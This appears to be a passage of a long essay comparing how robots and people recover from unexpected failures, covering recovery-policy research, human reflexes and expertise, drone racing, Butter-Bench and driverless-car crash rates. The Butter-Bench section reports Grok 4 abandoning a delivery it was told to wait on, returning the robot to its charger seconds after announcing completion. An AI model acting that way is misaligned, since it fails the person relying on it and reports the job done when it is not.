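Another remedy relies on different policies failing in different situations. Li and colleagues selected training scenarios in which π0.5 recovered less than 40 per cent of the time and some other policy more than 60 per cent. They used the other policies' successful runs to train a separate correction controller. After a deviation, it controls the arm for 30 steps and then returns control to π0.5. This raised success to 71.2 per cent, or to 75.5 per cent when the detector chose when the controller took over. The method works without rewinding the scene to an earlier state, but the controller can only learn responses that some other policy already has.

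### Learned recovery skills

Developers can also train recovery skills directly. In *CARE*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let a policy fail and measured how far the gripper was from the object when it closed, or how far the object was from its target when the gripper opened. They then generated new failures with similar errors and demonstrated short corrections. During a task, a program compares the three-dimensional positions of the gripper, object and target at these moments, then has the policy continue, make a small adjustment or repeat the step.

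On the developers' own recovery test, this system of checks and instructions raised π0's average success from 38.8 to 57.2 per cent for easy failures, such as a misplaced object. For hard ones, such as an object that had tipped over or a target that was already occupied, success rose only from 15.8 to 21.2 per cent. Both versions of π0 had trained on the same corrections, so the improvement came from using them at the right time. Somebody still has to define a geometric check for each new type of skill, although different tasks can then share it.

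ReCoVLA, a system from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, builds a library of recovery policies. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCoVLA*, describe three stages:

1. The base policy, a version of π0.5, attempts tasks in simulation. A VLM sorts its failures into categories, such as "the toolbox lid is still open".
2. For each category, reinforcement learning trains a small policy that corrects the base policy's actions. The reward depends on the stage of the repair, so moving towards the target earns nothing until the robot has grasped the object.
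3. On the real robot, a VLM examines five images taken 15 seconds apart and looks for a known category.

The robot then carries out

a = a_base + β · a_correction

where β is 1 if the VLM recognises a category in the library with enough confidence, and 0 otherwise. In simulation, the system completed 40 of 60 attempts at three tasks, compared with 22 for the base policy. Without the rule about stages, it completed 29. On a physical robot, the full system completed 37 of 60.

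If the failure is of an unknown type, β is 0 and the base policy continues alone, even though it may have caused the failure. Hu and colleagues explain that adding a new type means reproducing it in simulation and training another recovery policy, which the robot can't do during a task. ReCoVLA would therefore have no recovery for a locked toolbox if no simulated toolbox had ever been locked. Its responses are learned, but the types of failure that call for them must still be listed in advance. James Trevelyan's sheep-shearing robot had the same limitation because it matched each known sensor pattern to a specific recovery.

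### Can a few general skills cover many causes?

A robot often doesn't need to know why something went wrong to recover from an error. It can pick up an unbroken cup from the floor whatever made the cup fall, so a list of recovery skills can be much shorter than a list of causes. The robot could also combine a few skills, such as looking again, letting go, grasping again and moving an obstacle, in an order that nobody specified in advance.

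ReCoVLA's categories already have some of this generality. When Hu and colleagues replaced the pumpkin with a tomato, the cable with a roll of tape and the soda can with a taller one, the system completed 32 of 60 attempts, compared with 6 for the base policy. The category "an object is still on the ground" evidently covered objects that were not in the training data. Wen and colleagues' system goes further, choosing a repair by its predicted result without ever classifying the failure. The pause, random movement and reset that Santhanam and colleagues used also require no diagnosis.

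The results at level 4 of LIBERO-Recover are the strongest evidence against expecting too much from current policies. Moving an obstacle is a general skill, and the models could already pick up bowls, but they didn't use that ability when a bowl was in the way. CARE's recovery test doesn't settle whether training would fix this, because the policies had been trained on every type of recovery it included. A better test would leave one type of failure out of training and check whether the policy could handle it with its other skills.

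General skills also can't always replace a diagnosis. A door might not open because its hinge is stiff or because a child is leaning on it. When the plausible causes call for different actions, as they do here, the robot has to look again or ask somebody before it pulls.

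## How people recover from surprise, and when they do not

People at a stuck door also have to decide whether to pull harder, look again or ask somebody. They usually cope, using several mechanisms that work at different speeds. Reflexes begin within a twentieth of a second and practised corrections within a few tenths of a second, but working out an unfamiliar problem can take minutes.

### One stumble

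Suppose a woman carrying a tray of cups catches her right foot on a toy lorry. She can lift that foot over the lorry, or put it down at once and step over with the left.

Schillings and colleagues (2000), in *Muscular responses and movement strategies during stumbling over obstacles*, tripped people on a treadmill and found bursts of muscle activity about 40, 75, 110 and 160 milliseconds after the foot hit the obstacle. When tripped halfway through a step, people sometimes lifted the foot and sometimes lowered it, but for roughly the first 100 milliseconds their muscle activity was the same either way. The later bursts, not the first two, therefore determined how the person recovered.

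Research on the arm helps to explain this. Kurtzer (2015), in *Long-latency reflexes account for limb biomechanics through several supraspinal pathways*, describes three responses to a sudden push:

- The short-latency reflex begins after 20 to 45 milliseconds and comes from the spinal cord alone. Each muscle reacts only to its own stretching, and the person cannot change the reflex by intending to resist or give way.
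- The long-latency reflex, after 50 to 100 milliseconds, also involves the brain. It takes account of how movement at the elbow affects the shoulder. It is stronger when the person means to resist, but does not disappear when the person tries to yield.
- Voluntary reactions begin after 100 milliseconds at the earliest. They can connect almost any signal to any movement, such as flicking a finger when somebody taps the foot.

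Balance reactions follow a similar order but take a little longer. In *Balance perturbation evoked cortical N1 responses*, Payne and Ting (2020) put the automatic response at about 100 milliseconds and voluntary corrections after 150 milliseconds.

Practice can improve fast responses. *Primary motor cortex and fast feedback responses to mechanical perturbations* cites evidence that the long-latency response changes as people learn. In *Exposure to trips and slips with increasing unpredictability while walking*, people who tripped repeatedly became more stable as they recovered and more likely to lift the foot over the obstacle.

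Potocanac, Pijnappels and colleagues (2016), in *Two-stage muscle activity responses in decisions about leg movement adjustments*, tested whether people can change a recovery step after it has started. They tripped participants with 15-centimetre-high obstacles that sprang out of a walkway. On some trips, participants also had to avoid a rectangle of light projected where the foot would normally have landed. The table shows how the tripped leg's muscle activity on those trips differed from its activity on ordinary trips.

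| Time after contact | Change in the tripped leg |
|---|---|
| 107 ms | The calf muscle becomes less active |
| 171 ms | The shin muscle, which raises the toes, becomes less active |
| 235 ms | A muscle at the back of the thigh becomes more active and helps bring the foot down |
| 267 ms | The calf muscle becomes more active and points the toes down |
| 410 ms | The foot lands short of the rectangle, about 70 ms earlier than usual |

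The first change does not help shorten the step, because shortening it requires more calf activity rather than less. Potocanac and colleagues suggest that this change may act as a pause while the nervous system prepares the useful correction.

The participants had some advantages over the woman with the tray. The rectangle appeared 50 to 100 milliseconds before the trip, and they soon came to expect it. On 14 later trips without a rectangle, they still shortened their steps, in 9 cases by enough to have avoided a rectangle. The main analysis also covered only seven young adults, all of whom had avoided the rectangle every time by shortening their steps.

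They did not have to work out what to do either, because the experimenters had already told them. Reflexes and practised corrections keep the woman with the tray upright before she knows what she tripped on. She begins to act deliberately after her foot lands, when she looks down, finds the lorry and decides whether to move it.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

*Skills, Rules, and Knowledge; Signals, Signs, and Symbols, and Other Distinctions* (Rasmussen, 1983) proposed three levels for slower behaviour, such as running an industrial plant. Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly with little conscious control, as when somebody carries a tray across a familiar room. Dreyfus thought no set of rules could capture this kind of skill. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar sign and follows a stored procedure, such as lifting a door slightly when it sticks. In knowledge-based behaviour,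 no stored procedure fits, so the person has to plan from a goal and an understanding of how things work.

A plant operator may use one flow meter at all three levels. Turning a valve to keep the meter's needle on a mark is a skill. If the meter shows a flow when the valve is closed, the operator follows a rule and recalibrates it. If it still shows a flow afterwards, the operator has to think about where the liquid could be going, and may suspect a leak.

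Johnson lists the typical errors at each level in *Rasmussen*. Skilled movements vary from one occasion to the next. People using rules may misclassify a situation, apply the wrong rule or misremember the right one. At the knowledge level, they may have incomplete knowledge or too much to do at once. A misclassification can be hard to recover from, because someone who thinks the situation is familiar has no reason to start reasoning about it.

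### How fire commanders decide

Experienced people can handle many unusual events without extended reasoning. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 fire commanders, who had 23 years of experience on average, about difficult incidents. The researchers report that in over 80 per cent of cases the commanders recognised a typical situation and an action that went with it. They found evidence of commanders comparing two or more options in fewer than 12 per cent of cases.

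Klein called these "recognition-primed" decisions. The commander recognises a kind of fire, which brings to mind how the fire should develop and what usually works. In the fuller version of the model, the commander then imagines carrying out that action at this fire, gives the order if it would work, and otherwise adapts it or considers the next action that comes to mind. This saves time because the commander needs only one plan that is good enough.

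The percentages come from the commanders' memories of past incidents, and they may have forgotten options they rejected within a second or without noticing. The percentages also show only how the commanders decided and don't measure how often they were right.

In his later book *Sources of Power*, Klein describes a lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The fire did not respond as he expected, and the living room was too hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he had not known about. He had recognised only that events did not fit his explanation of the fire, but leaving was safe under almost any other explanation. People are more likely to tell a story like this when the decision turns out well, so it does not show how reliable such feelings are.

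### When no familiar rule fits

The lieutenant could leave the house without knowing what was wrong, but someone who still wants the cupboard open needs to work out why it is stuck. Suppose a man thinks the hinge is stiff and pulls harder. The top of the door moves a little but the bottom does not, which a stiff hinge would not explain. He suspects that something has jammed the bottom edge, kneels down and finds a spoon in the gap. Pulling harder did not open the door, but it gave him the information he needed to revise his explanation.

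People can also learn from a surprise. The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson proposed in 1996 that they learn from errors by narrowing the conditions under which they apply a rule. Choi and Ohlsson (2010), in *Learning from Failures for Cognitive Flexibility*, contrast this with two older theories. In one, a failure weakens the rule everywhere, so a person who encountered one jammed door would be less inclined to pull any handle. In the other, the learner looks for features that separate failures from successes, but there may be many such features, and most will be accidental.

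Ohlsson's learner already has some knowledge of how things ought to be, in the form of constraints. Each constraint has a relevance condition, C_r, and a satisfaction condition, C_s. Let O_a be the facts that an action adds to the situation. If the action makes a constraint relevant but leaves it unsatisfied, one way to revise the rule is to add these preconditions:

(C_r − O_a) ∪ (C_s − O_a)

Suppose the rule is "to build a tower, put block A on block B", and the constraint is that if A is on B, the two must have the same colour. The learner puts a red block on a blue one.

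1. The relevance condition is "A is on B". The action itself made this true, so C_r − O_a is empty.
2. The satisfaction condition is "A and B have the same colour". The action did not add this fact, so it remains in C_s − O_a.
3. The new rule is "put A on B if they have the same colour".

The learner has corrected the rule after a single failure and can still use it for other blocks. Correcting rules after failures is also a practical way to cope with the qualification problem, because nobody has to list every precondition in advance. It works only where people can survive the errors from which they learn the missing preconditions.

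Choi and Ohlsson put the method into a computer program. In one test, the program learned to reach a destination through one waypoint, and the researchers then removed the second half of the route. The program got stuck, learned not to enter places with no way out, and found a route through another waypoint. The test shows that the method can work, but it is not evidence that people learn this way.

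Narrowing a rule also does not produce a replacement. The program needed a separate problem-solver to find the second route, just as the man at the cupboard had to think of looking for a spoon. A learner without the relevant constraint would not detect the error.

### How much a person can keep in mind

The man at the cupboard has to remember what he has tried, what happened and which explanations are still possible. Working memory, which holds information during thought, is small. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller observed that people can usually repeat back about seven items, such as digits. In 2001 Nelson Cowan put the limit at about four when people can't rehearse the items or combine them into larger groups. The two figures are compatible because people could do both with Miller's lists.

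Miller used the word "chunk" for a group of items that a person remembers as one. The sequence 101100011110 has twelve digits, too many for most people to remember. Someone who has practised reading binary numbers can divide it into 101, 100, 011 and 110, remember these as 5, 4, 3 and 6, and reconstruct all twelve digits from those four chunks.

K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported in 1980 that a student had increased the number of digits he could remember from 7 to 79 over more than 200 hours of practice. He was a keen runner and remembered many groups of digits as running times. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could remember only about six, because he had learned to group digits into chunks but had not enlarged his working memory.

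Experience probably helps a fire commander in a similar way. The commander can treat "basement fire" as a single chunk that includes the heat, the quiet and the danger to the floor, while a new recruit has to consider each separately. Practice also turns some movements into skills that need little attention, which leaves more attention for the problem. But experts lose part of this advantage when a situation doesn't match any of their chunks, which is when they most need to reason.

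### Seventeen falls an hour

Adults who recover easily from a stumble have had a great deal of practice. Adolph and colleagues (2012), in *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, found that infants aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour during free play. Jarrett (2012), in *Why do toddlers bother learning to walk?*, extrapolates this to about 100 falls in six hours of activity. A child who was active for that long every day would fall about 3,000 times a month. The real number is uncertain because an hour in a playroom may not be typical of the day, but it is clearly very large, and most of these falls do no harm.

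Infants learn more than which surfaces are dangerous. *Learning to Move* (Adolph, 2008) describes experiments in which infants met slopes, gaps and narrow bridges that were new to them. Infants who had just started crawling or walking plunged down slopes too steep for them. Those with more experience tried the slopes they could manage and refused the others, even at their first encounter. Experienced walkers chose gentler slopes when experimenters loaded them with lead weights, which reduced the steepest slope they could manage by 4 or 5 degrees. Some infants surprised the experimenters by crossing a narrow bridge with a wobbly rubber handrail by leaning back on the rail like a windsurfer.

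Adolph found that this flexibility did not transfer from an old posture to a new one, and that learning took just as long the second time. New walkers who avoided a 36-degree slope on their hands and knees tried to walk down the same slope moments later. Infants who could judge a gap accurately while sitting fell into it when crawling. Adolph attributes this to differences in the muscles, viewpoint and balance that each posture involves. Infants therefore have to learn that a slope is dangerous separately for each way of moving.

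### Pilots who know the drill

Airline pilots practise emergencies repeatedly, often in the same form each time. A 2013 study by Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, described in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), tested whether this prepares them for surprises. In a Boeing 747 simulator, 18 airline pilots faced a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. They responded well and much alike when these events came in the familiar way, but when the same kinds of event came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly.

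The pilots could still recover from a stall, since they did so in the familiar drills. But in a drill, pilots know which event is coming, so they do not have to notice or identify the problem. In Rasmussen's terms, the pilots had the rule and the skill but did not reliably recognise the sign that called for them. Surprise may also have interfered with their thinking directly, and comparing expected with unexpected events cannot separate these two explanations.

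Varied training can help people handle surprise. Landman and colleagues (2018) trained one group of pilots with unpredictable, varied scenarios and another with predictable ones. The two groups performed about equally well in the control tests, but the first group later applied its training more successfully in an unexpected situation. This suggests that predictable tests can miss a difference that matters in a real emergency. However, the unexpected situation still called for principles the pilots had practised, so the study does not show that varied training would help in an event where those principles were useless.

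### Persisting with a method that used to work

Pilots surprised by an emergency may fail to use a method they know. People can also keep using a method that no longer suits the task, as Abraham Luchins showed in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water.

In one puzzle, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to measure out 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour from it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice: 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. Luchins gave people several puzzles that they could solve in the same way, followed by these two:

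| Jars | Amount wanted | Practised method | Simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20 | 23 − 3 = 20 |
| 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42, wrong | 28 − 3 = 25 |

Most people who had practised the long method also used it for the first of these, while people without that practice nearly always found the simple method. The practised group only had to do some extra pouring, and reusing a reliable method is often sensible. The habit was a more serious problem on the second puzzle, where the long method gives the wrong answer. Many practised people failed to solve it, although it needs only one subtraction and almost everyone without the practice succeeded. Luchins had some participants write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the later puzzles, which helped some but not all.

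Expertise does not prevent people from fixating on their first idea. In 2008 Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave strong chess players a position with a familiar winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. Players who had found the familiar sequence said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the first. They did not realize that their first idea was still directing their attention.

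### What is special about human recovery

People often respond well to a surprise without needing to understand it. A reflex that starts 40 milliseconds after a person trips is as automatic as a machine's preset response, and a fire commander who recognises a kind of fire relies on having seen many like it. People also misclassify situations, repeat methods that have stopped working and sometimes fail to apply a lesson to a closely related task. This evidence does not support the idea that people have a general ability to handle whatever happens.

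People can also change their approach to a problem while they are still dealing with it, which is a more unusual ability. Someone pulling on a stuck door can stop, form a different idea of why it is stuck, and use knowledge from elsewhere, such as how a spoon can wedge a drawer. One failure may be enough to change what that person does at the next door. The evidence for this ability is less exact than measurements of reflexes because much of it comes from interviews and individual cases. Changing approach takes time and requires some sign that the first explanation is wrong. Someone who trips has only a few tenths of a second before the foot lands, so they have to rely on reflexes and earlier practice.

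## People and robots compared on the same tasks

If a person fetches the key to a locked cupboard and a robot keeps pulling at the door, the person has done better, but the result doesn't show why. The person may have better hands, may have felt the bolt catch, or may have lived in the house for years. To find out whether people are better at deciding what to do, a comparison has to hold several other things fixed:

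- Body: if one side has five fingers and the other has a two-pronged gripper, the test also measures hardware.
- Sensors: a person in the kitchen can feel, hear and look around, while the robot may have only one camera.
- Practice: both sides should know the task and the place about equally well.
- Time: a slow method may win if there is no time limit, and lose if there is one.
- Outside help: if an engineer resets the robot after each failure, some of the recovery is the engineer's.
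- Situations: an organiser who picks only unlocked cupboards favours the robot.

No experimenter can equalise all of these. An adult has decades of practice with doors, even when tested in an unfamiliar house.

### A person at the robot's controls

A person who teleoperates the robot has the same body and, ideally, the same sensor readings as the robot's own controller. Let S(c, b) be the success rate of controller c with body b. The gap between a person working by hand and a robot working alone then splits into two parts:

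S(person, own body) − S(policy, robot) = [S(person, own body) − S(person, robot)] + [S(person, robot) − S(policy, robot)]

Suppose people put the cup away in 98 per cent of attempts by hand and 80 per cent when they steer the robot, while the robot's own policy succeeds in 45 per cent. The body, the sensors and the remote controls account for 18 points of the 53-point gap between people and the policy, and the robot's decisions and movements account for the other 35. Awkward remote controls lower people's success rate when they steer the robot, so 35 points is probably an underestimate.

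Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a company event in October 2024. People apparently controlled them remotely, according to Understanding AI (2026), a technology newsletter. If so, the robots' hardware was good enough for bartending, but their software was not.

### Butter-Bench

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), a study by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real workplaces, compared people and large language models (LLMs) controlling the same robot. The robot was small and wheeled, with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray but no arms. The LLM chose among simple commands, such as driving a given distance, turning, taking a photograph, going to a point on the map or sending a message. Conventional software carried out the commands, so weak motor control could not explain much of the result.

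The robot had six tasks in an office:

- Search: find some packages near the exit.
- Infer: work out from the labels which package contains butter.
- Absence: bring butter to a person who is no longer at the desk marked on the map, and either ask where the person is or keep looking.
- Wait: deliver the butter and stay until the person has taken it.
- Plan: reach the kitchen in moves of at most four metres.
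- Full delivery: collect the butter in the kitchen, deliver it and return to the charger within 15 minutes.

Each model tried each task five times. Three people used the same commands through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the office layout beforehand.

| Controller | Search | Infer | Absence | Wait | Plan | Full delivery | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
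| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 27% |
| Grok 4 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The percentages are consistent with each person trying each task once. If so, people succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts and the best model in 12 of 30. That gap is too large to be explained by chance, but the result for any single task is unreliable, because three attempts at a task that people complete only 40 per cent of the time would all succeed about once in 16 tests.

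The Absence task comes closest to an unanticipated situation, because the map is wrong and the instruction doesn't mention it. The models failed all 30 attempts. Their instructions may have contributed, since the models were told that Andon Labs was very busy and that they should ask questions only when a task required it. But a model could also have passed by continuing to search. On the Wait task, Grok 4 sent the robot back to its charger six seconds after announcing the delivery.

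Some scores don't show how the robot got its result. The researchers judged that Claude Opus 4.1's 60 per cent on the Plan task was mostly luck. The models tended to pick points in a straight line to the kitchen, through the walls, and over repeated failures the robot drifted around the corner until the kitchen was within reach. On the Infer task, Claude Opus 4.1 picked the right bag as the likely one, turned the robot for a closer look, lost sight of the packages and gave up. The attempt counted as a failure, although looking again is often sensible.

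Gemini ER 1.5 scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Google had trained it specifically to reason about physical tasks. This is weak evidence against such training, because Gemini ER 1.5 may be based on a smaller model and failed three full deliveries by asking too many questions.

The robot also drove down stairs. The models began to avoid stairs once the researchers told them that the robot had wheels, but Sharrock and colleagues point out that nobody can list every physical limitation in advance. The qualification problem therefore arises even in a system that needs no logical axioms. Even a correct decision could end badly. In one case, the robot approached some stairs to photograph them for a warning, but it moved clumsily and went over the edge.

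The best-known episode in Andon Labs' post *LLM robots can't pass butter* happened outside the scored tasks, when the robot's battery was running down and the charging dock seemed to have failed. The first replies from the controlling model, the older Claude Sonnet 3.5, sensibly reported that docking had timed out and recommended that a person check the dock for obstacles and power. But the program only repeated the instruction to redock. The replies grew longer and stranger, and after more than 20 rounds they included a mock therapy session and the lyrics of a musical about docking.

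The system in this episode lacked a fallback. The model had proposed the right remedy, but nothing passed its request to a person or stopped the loop. The text it produced is not evidence that it was distressed, since a language model can write a parody of a breakdown as easily as any other text. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the episode with newer models, although Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt.

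Andon Labs designed the commands for language models, which makes the people's higher success rate more impressive. However, people took longer than the models on every task, so a strict time limit could have changed the result. All six models date from 2025, and their scores do not establish how the much stronger models released since then would do.

### Racing drones against champions

In drone racing, people and robots can compete with nearly the same machine. Human pilots are already teleoperators, since they fly by watching video from the drone's camera in a headset. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes races between a robot drone called Swift and three champion pilots. The drones matched in weight, shape and propulsion, and the pilots had a week to practise on the seven-gate, 75-metre track. Swift won 15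 of 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second.

Swift and the pilots sensed the track differently. Swift had a motion sensor, while the pilots could not feel their drones accelerate. Swift also responded within about 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots. At 22 metres per second, roughly Swift's top speed, a drone travels about four metres in those extra 180 milliseconds. The pilots' cameras, however, delivered four times as many images per second as Swift's.

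The researchers had prepared Swift for this particular track by flying it there under an external tracking system, measuring the errors in its perception and simulator, and training the policy further with those errors included. Swift hit a gate or its opponent in eight of its ten defeats and was too slow in the other two.

Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that people cope better than Swift when conditions change. A human pilot can crash at full speed and keep flying if the drone still works, but Swift was not trained to recover from a crash. A change in lighting could also make its perception fail. These claims are plausible, but the team did not test them, for example by dimming the lights between practice and the race.

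Later contests allowed less preparation. In *On Your Own* (2025), a drone outperformed professional pilots in an arena where its developers could use a tracking system to tune it. Without such a system, the drone was only competitive with a champion.

A drone race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 limited each autonomous drone to one camera and a motion sensor, and banned external tracking and precise measurement of the track. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winner, which beat three champion human pilots in a knockout. It finished its first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the fastest human pilot in the knockout took more than 19. But the published results give no finishing time for any of its three opponents, or for the drone itself in the final, so it won partly because people failed to finish.

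MonoRace still completed the course when a badly placed cable made half of its camera images unusable. Its software discarded measurements that didn't fit its estimate of where the drone was, so it needed no information about the cable. But MonoRace depended heavily on an accurate map of the track, rectangular gates of a known size and precise camera calibration, according to *SkyDreamer* (2025). Bahnam and colleagues write that people adapt to gates of another shape without training, which their drone could not do. It also could not detect other drones, and flew into one in a four-drone race.

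In January 2026, however, a human pilot beat an autonomous drone in Abu Dhabi. South Korea's Minchan Kim and the drone, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, had won four heats each when the drone clipped a gate in the deciding heat and failed to recover, according to Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. The drone's team had recorded the fastest autonomous lap of the championship, 12.032 seconds, DroneDJ's *Humans vs. AI drones* reports. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the team, said the difference was that Kim could recover after a fall. She also said that unfamiliar lighting and disturbances from nearby drones could make an autonomous drone lose control.

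Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained drones against varied simulated opponents to teach them to avoid collisions, then raced the drones against Marvin Schaepper, a Swiss champion who had also raced Swift. The table shows how much of the course each side completed on average before a crash ended the run.

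| Race | Autonomous drones | Schaepper |
|---|---|---|
| Alone on the track | 100% | 100% |
| One drone against Schaepper | 100% | 53% |
| Three drones against Schaepper | 92% | 58% |

Schaepper flew perfectly when alone but often crashed when racing other drones. The researchers suggest that he took more risks because he was usually behind. But he had only the view from his own camera, while a tracking system gave each autonomous drone the positions and speeds of all its rivals, so he may have crashed partly because he could not see them. The test can't separate these explanations because the sensors were unequal and there were only five races of one kind and four of the other.

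Varied training helped here, as it did with household robots, but performance fell when the group was larger than any used in training. The policy was trained in groups of up to four drones. In simulated races between eight copies of it, the drones completed 56 per cent of the course on average, down from about 90 per cent with four.

These races do not show that only people can recover when a run goes wrong. Champion pilots also crash out, and nobody has published a count of how often pilots and autonomous drones recover. A clearer test would let both practise on one track, then change the lighting, the gate shapes or the number of rivals just before the race.

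### The sprint and the laundry

On 26 August 2026, the humanoid robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58 seconds. Reports of the robot's time differ mainly because robots of this model set three records in five days. It ran 9.39 seconds in a heat on 22 August and 8.86 seconds in a second-chance round on 25 August (Global Times, *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close*, 2026). The Associated Press first reported 8.84 seconds for the final, then corrected it to 8.64 (*A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly*, 2026). The Beijing government also gives 8.64 seconds (*2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude*, 2026).

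The 2025 winner took 21.50 seconds, according to The Indian Express' *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026), so the improvement is large. But the comparison between people and robots holds almost nothing constant except the distance. Engineers can redesign a robot between races. The makers of Lightning, a rival robot, lengthened its legs by 10 centimetres before the games. The clock also stopped at the finish line, which favoured robots that could not stop safely. Several robots, including the champion, crashed into a padded barrier, and staff carried nearly all the robots away on stretchers.

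The amount of human help varied between events. SBS (2026), citing the technology company Huawei, reports that more than 40 per cent of events required robots to act entirely by themselves. A medal from the games therefore doesn't show how much a robot did without human help.

In *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University compares sprinting with doing laundry. A sprinter runs along a flat track in a known direction to a fixed finish line. A shirt in the laundry may be inside out, with one sleeve under a towel, and it changes shape as soon as somebody lifts a corner. Fung writes that no robot can yet reliably handle the whole process of carrying, sorting, washing, drying, folding and ironing.

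Sunday Robotics reported a near-perfect record for folding one garment, which suggests that robots can become very reliable at individual steps. They have been less reliable across a broader set of chores. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 manipulation tasks, most of them easy for an eight-year-old. Understanding AI reports that Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of them within four months. Its robot succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts and usually took four to ten times as long as a person. Before it could turn a sock inside out, it needed 176 successful demonstrations, about eight hours of data.

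A record measures the best result under one set of conditions, while a household robot needs acceptable results under most conditions. Suppose one robot folds a shirt in 20 seconds if the shirt lies flat and otherwise fails, and another folds any shirt in three minutes. The slower robot would be more useful in a home, even though the faster one would win a race to fold a flat shirt. The sprint is good evidence that legged robots now have fast motors and excellent balance on a track, but it is almost no evidence of what the same robot would do with a trapped sleeve.

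The games also included household and service events. The Beijing government's page reports that many robots arranged nameplates, printed documents and shredded paper autonomously. These events would be far more informative than the sprint if the results included success rates, along with the times people took to do the same jobs in the same room.

### Crash rates of driverless cars

Driverless cars have driven enough miles for researchers to compare them with people statistically. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by American insurers, found that Waymo's cars had roughly 65 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. Waymo itself reports 94 per cent fewer accidents with serious injuries. The article also reports that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during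 their introduction in Austin, so Waymo's results don't apply to driverless cars in general.

Comparing crashes per mile between people and driverless cars requires the same kinds of miles and the same definition of a crash for both. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, mostly Waymo employees, published a detailed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver. They calculated the human rate from police-reported crashes in the same cities, adjusted it to the areas where Waymo's cars drove, and allowed for unreported injury crashes.

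The largest improvement was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's rate was 96 per cent lower for crashes that injured somebody (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99) and 91 per cent lower for crashes that set off an airbag (76 to 98). Waymo was not significantly worse in any type of crash studied. This is strong evidence about ordinary city driving, but it comes from the company that makes the cars, and the data end before Waymo opened its freeway service to the public.

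Comparing death rates requires far more data because deaths are so rare. If people die at a rate of r per mile, the chance of no deaths in m miles is e^(−rm). In a 2016 report, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND used the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of no deaths falls to 5 per cent after about 275 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive that far without a death before anyone could claim with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was lower.

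In *Nature Communications* in 2024, Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding compared crashes of 2,100 vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with those of 35,113 human-driven vehicles. The automated vehicles did better in most similar situations, but they were 5.25 times as likely to crash at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely to crash while turning. The study matched crashes with other crashes instead of counting crashes per mile, so the first ratio would be too high if the test fleets did much of their driving at dusk. Although the ratios do not reliably measure how dangerous those conditions are, they are a good reason to examine them separately.

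### Fewer crashes, worse surprises

A self-driving car can have a much lower crash rate than human drivers and still handle unusual scenes worse than they do, because nearly all miles driven are ordinary.

| Kind of driving | Share of miles | Human crashes per million miles | Driverless crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 4 | 1 |
| Unusual scenes | 0.1% | 40 | 400 |
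| All | 100% | 4.04 | 1.40 |

The driverless car crashes 65 per cent less often than a human driver overall, but it is ten times as dangerous in unusual situations. It has no driver who might drink, fall asleep or look at a phone, and its sensors cover every direction at once. These advantages help in ordinary driving but are less useful when, for example, a police officer waves the car through a red light.

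Passengers may reasonably prefer the car with the lower crash total. They would not be safer with a driver who handles roadblocks well but often falls asleep. But an engineer who looked only at the total would not see where the remaining crashes occur, and might not look for the cause.

Crash rates also leave out much of what goes wrong. A car may pass a loading school bus, block an intersection during a power cut or drive into a closed lane without hitting anything. Sudden stops can also hurt people inside the car without a collision. Engadget cites a TechCrunch report that Waymo and Zoox test drivers suffered dozens of injuries in 2025, including sprains and whiplash from such stops.

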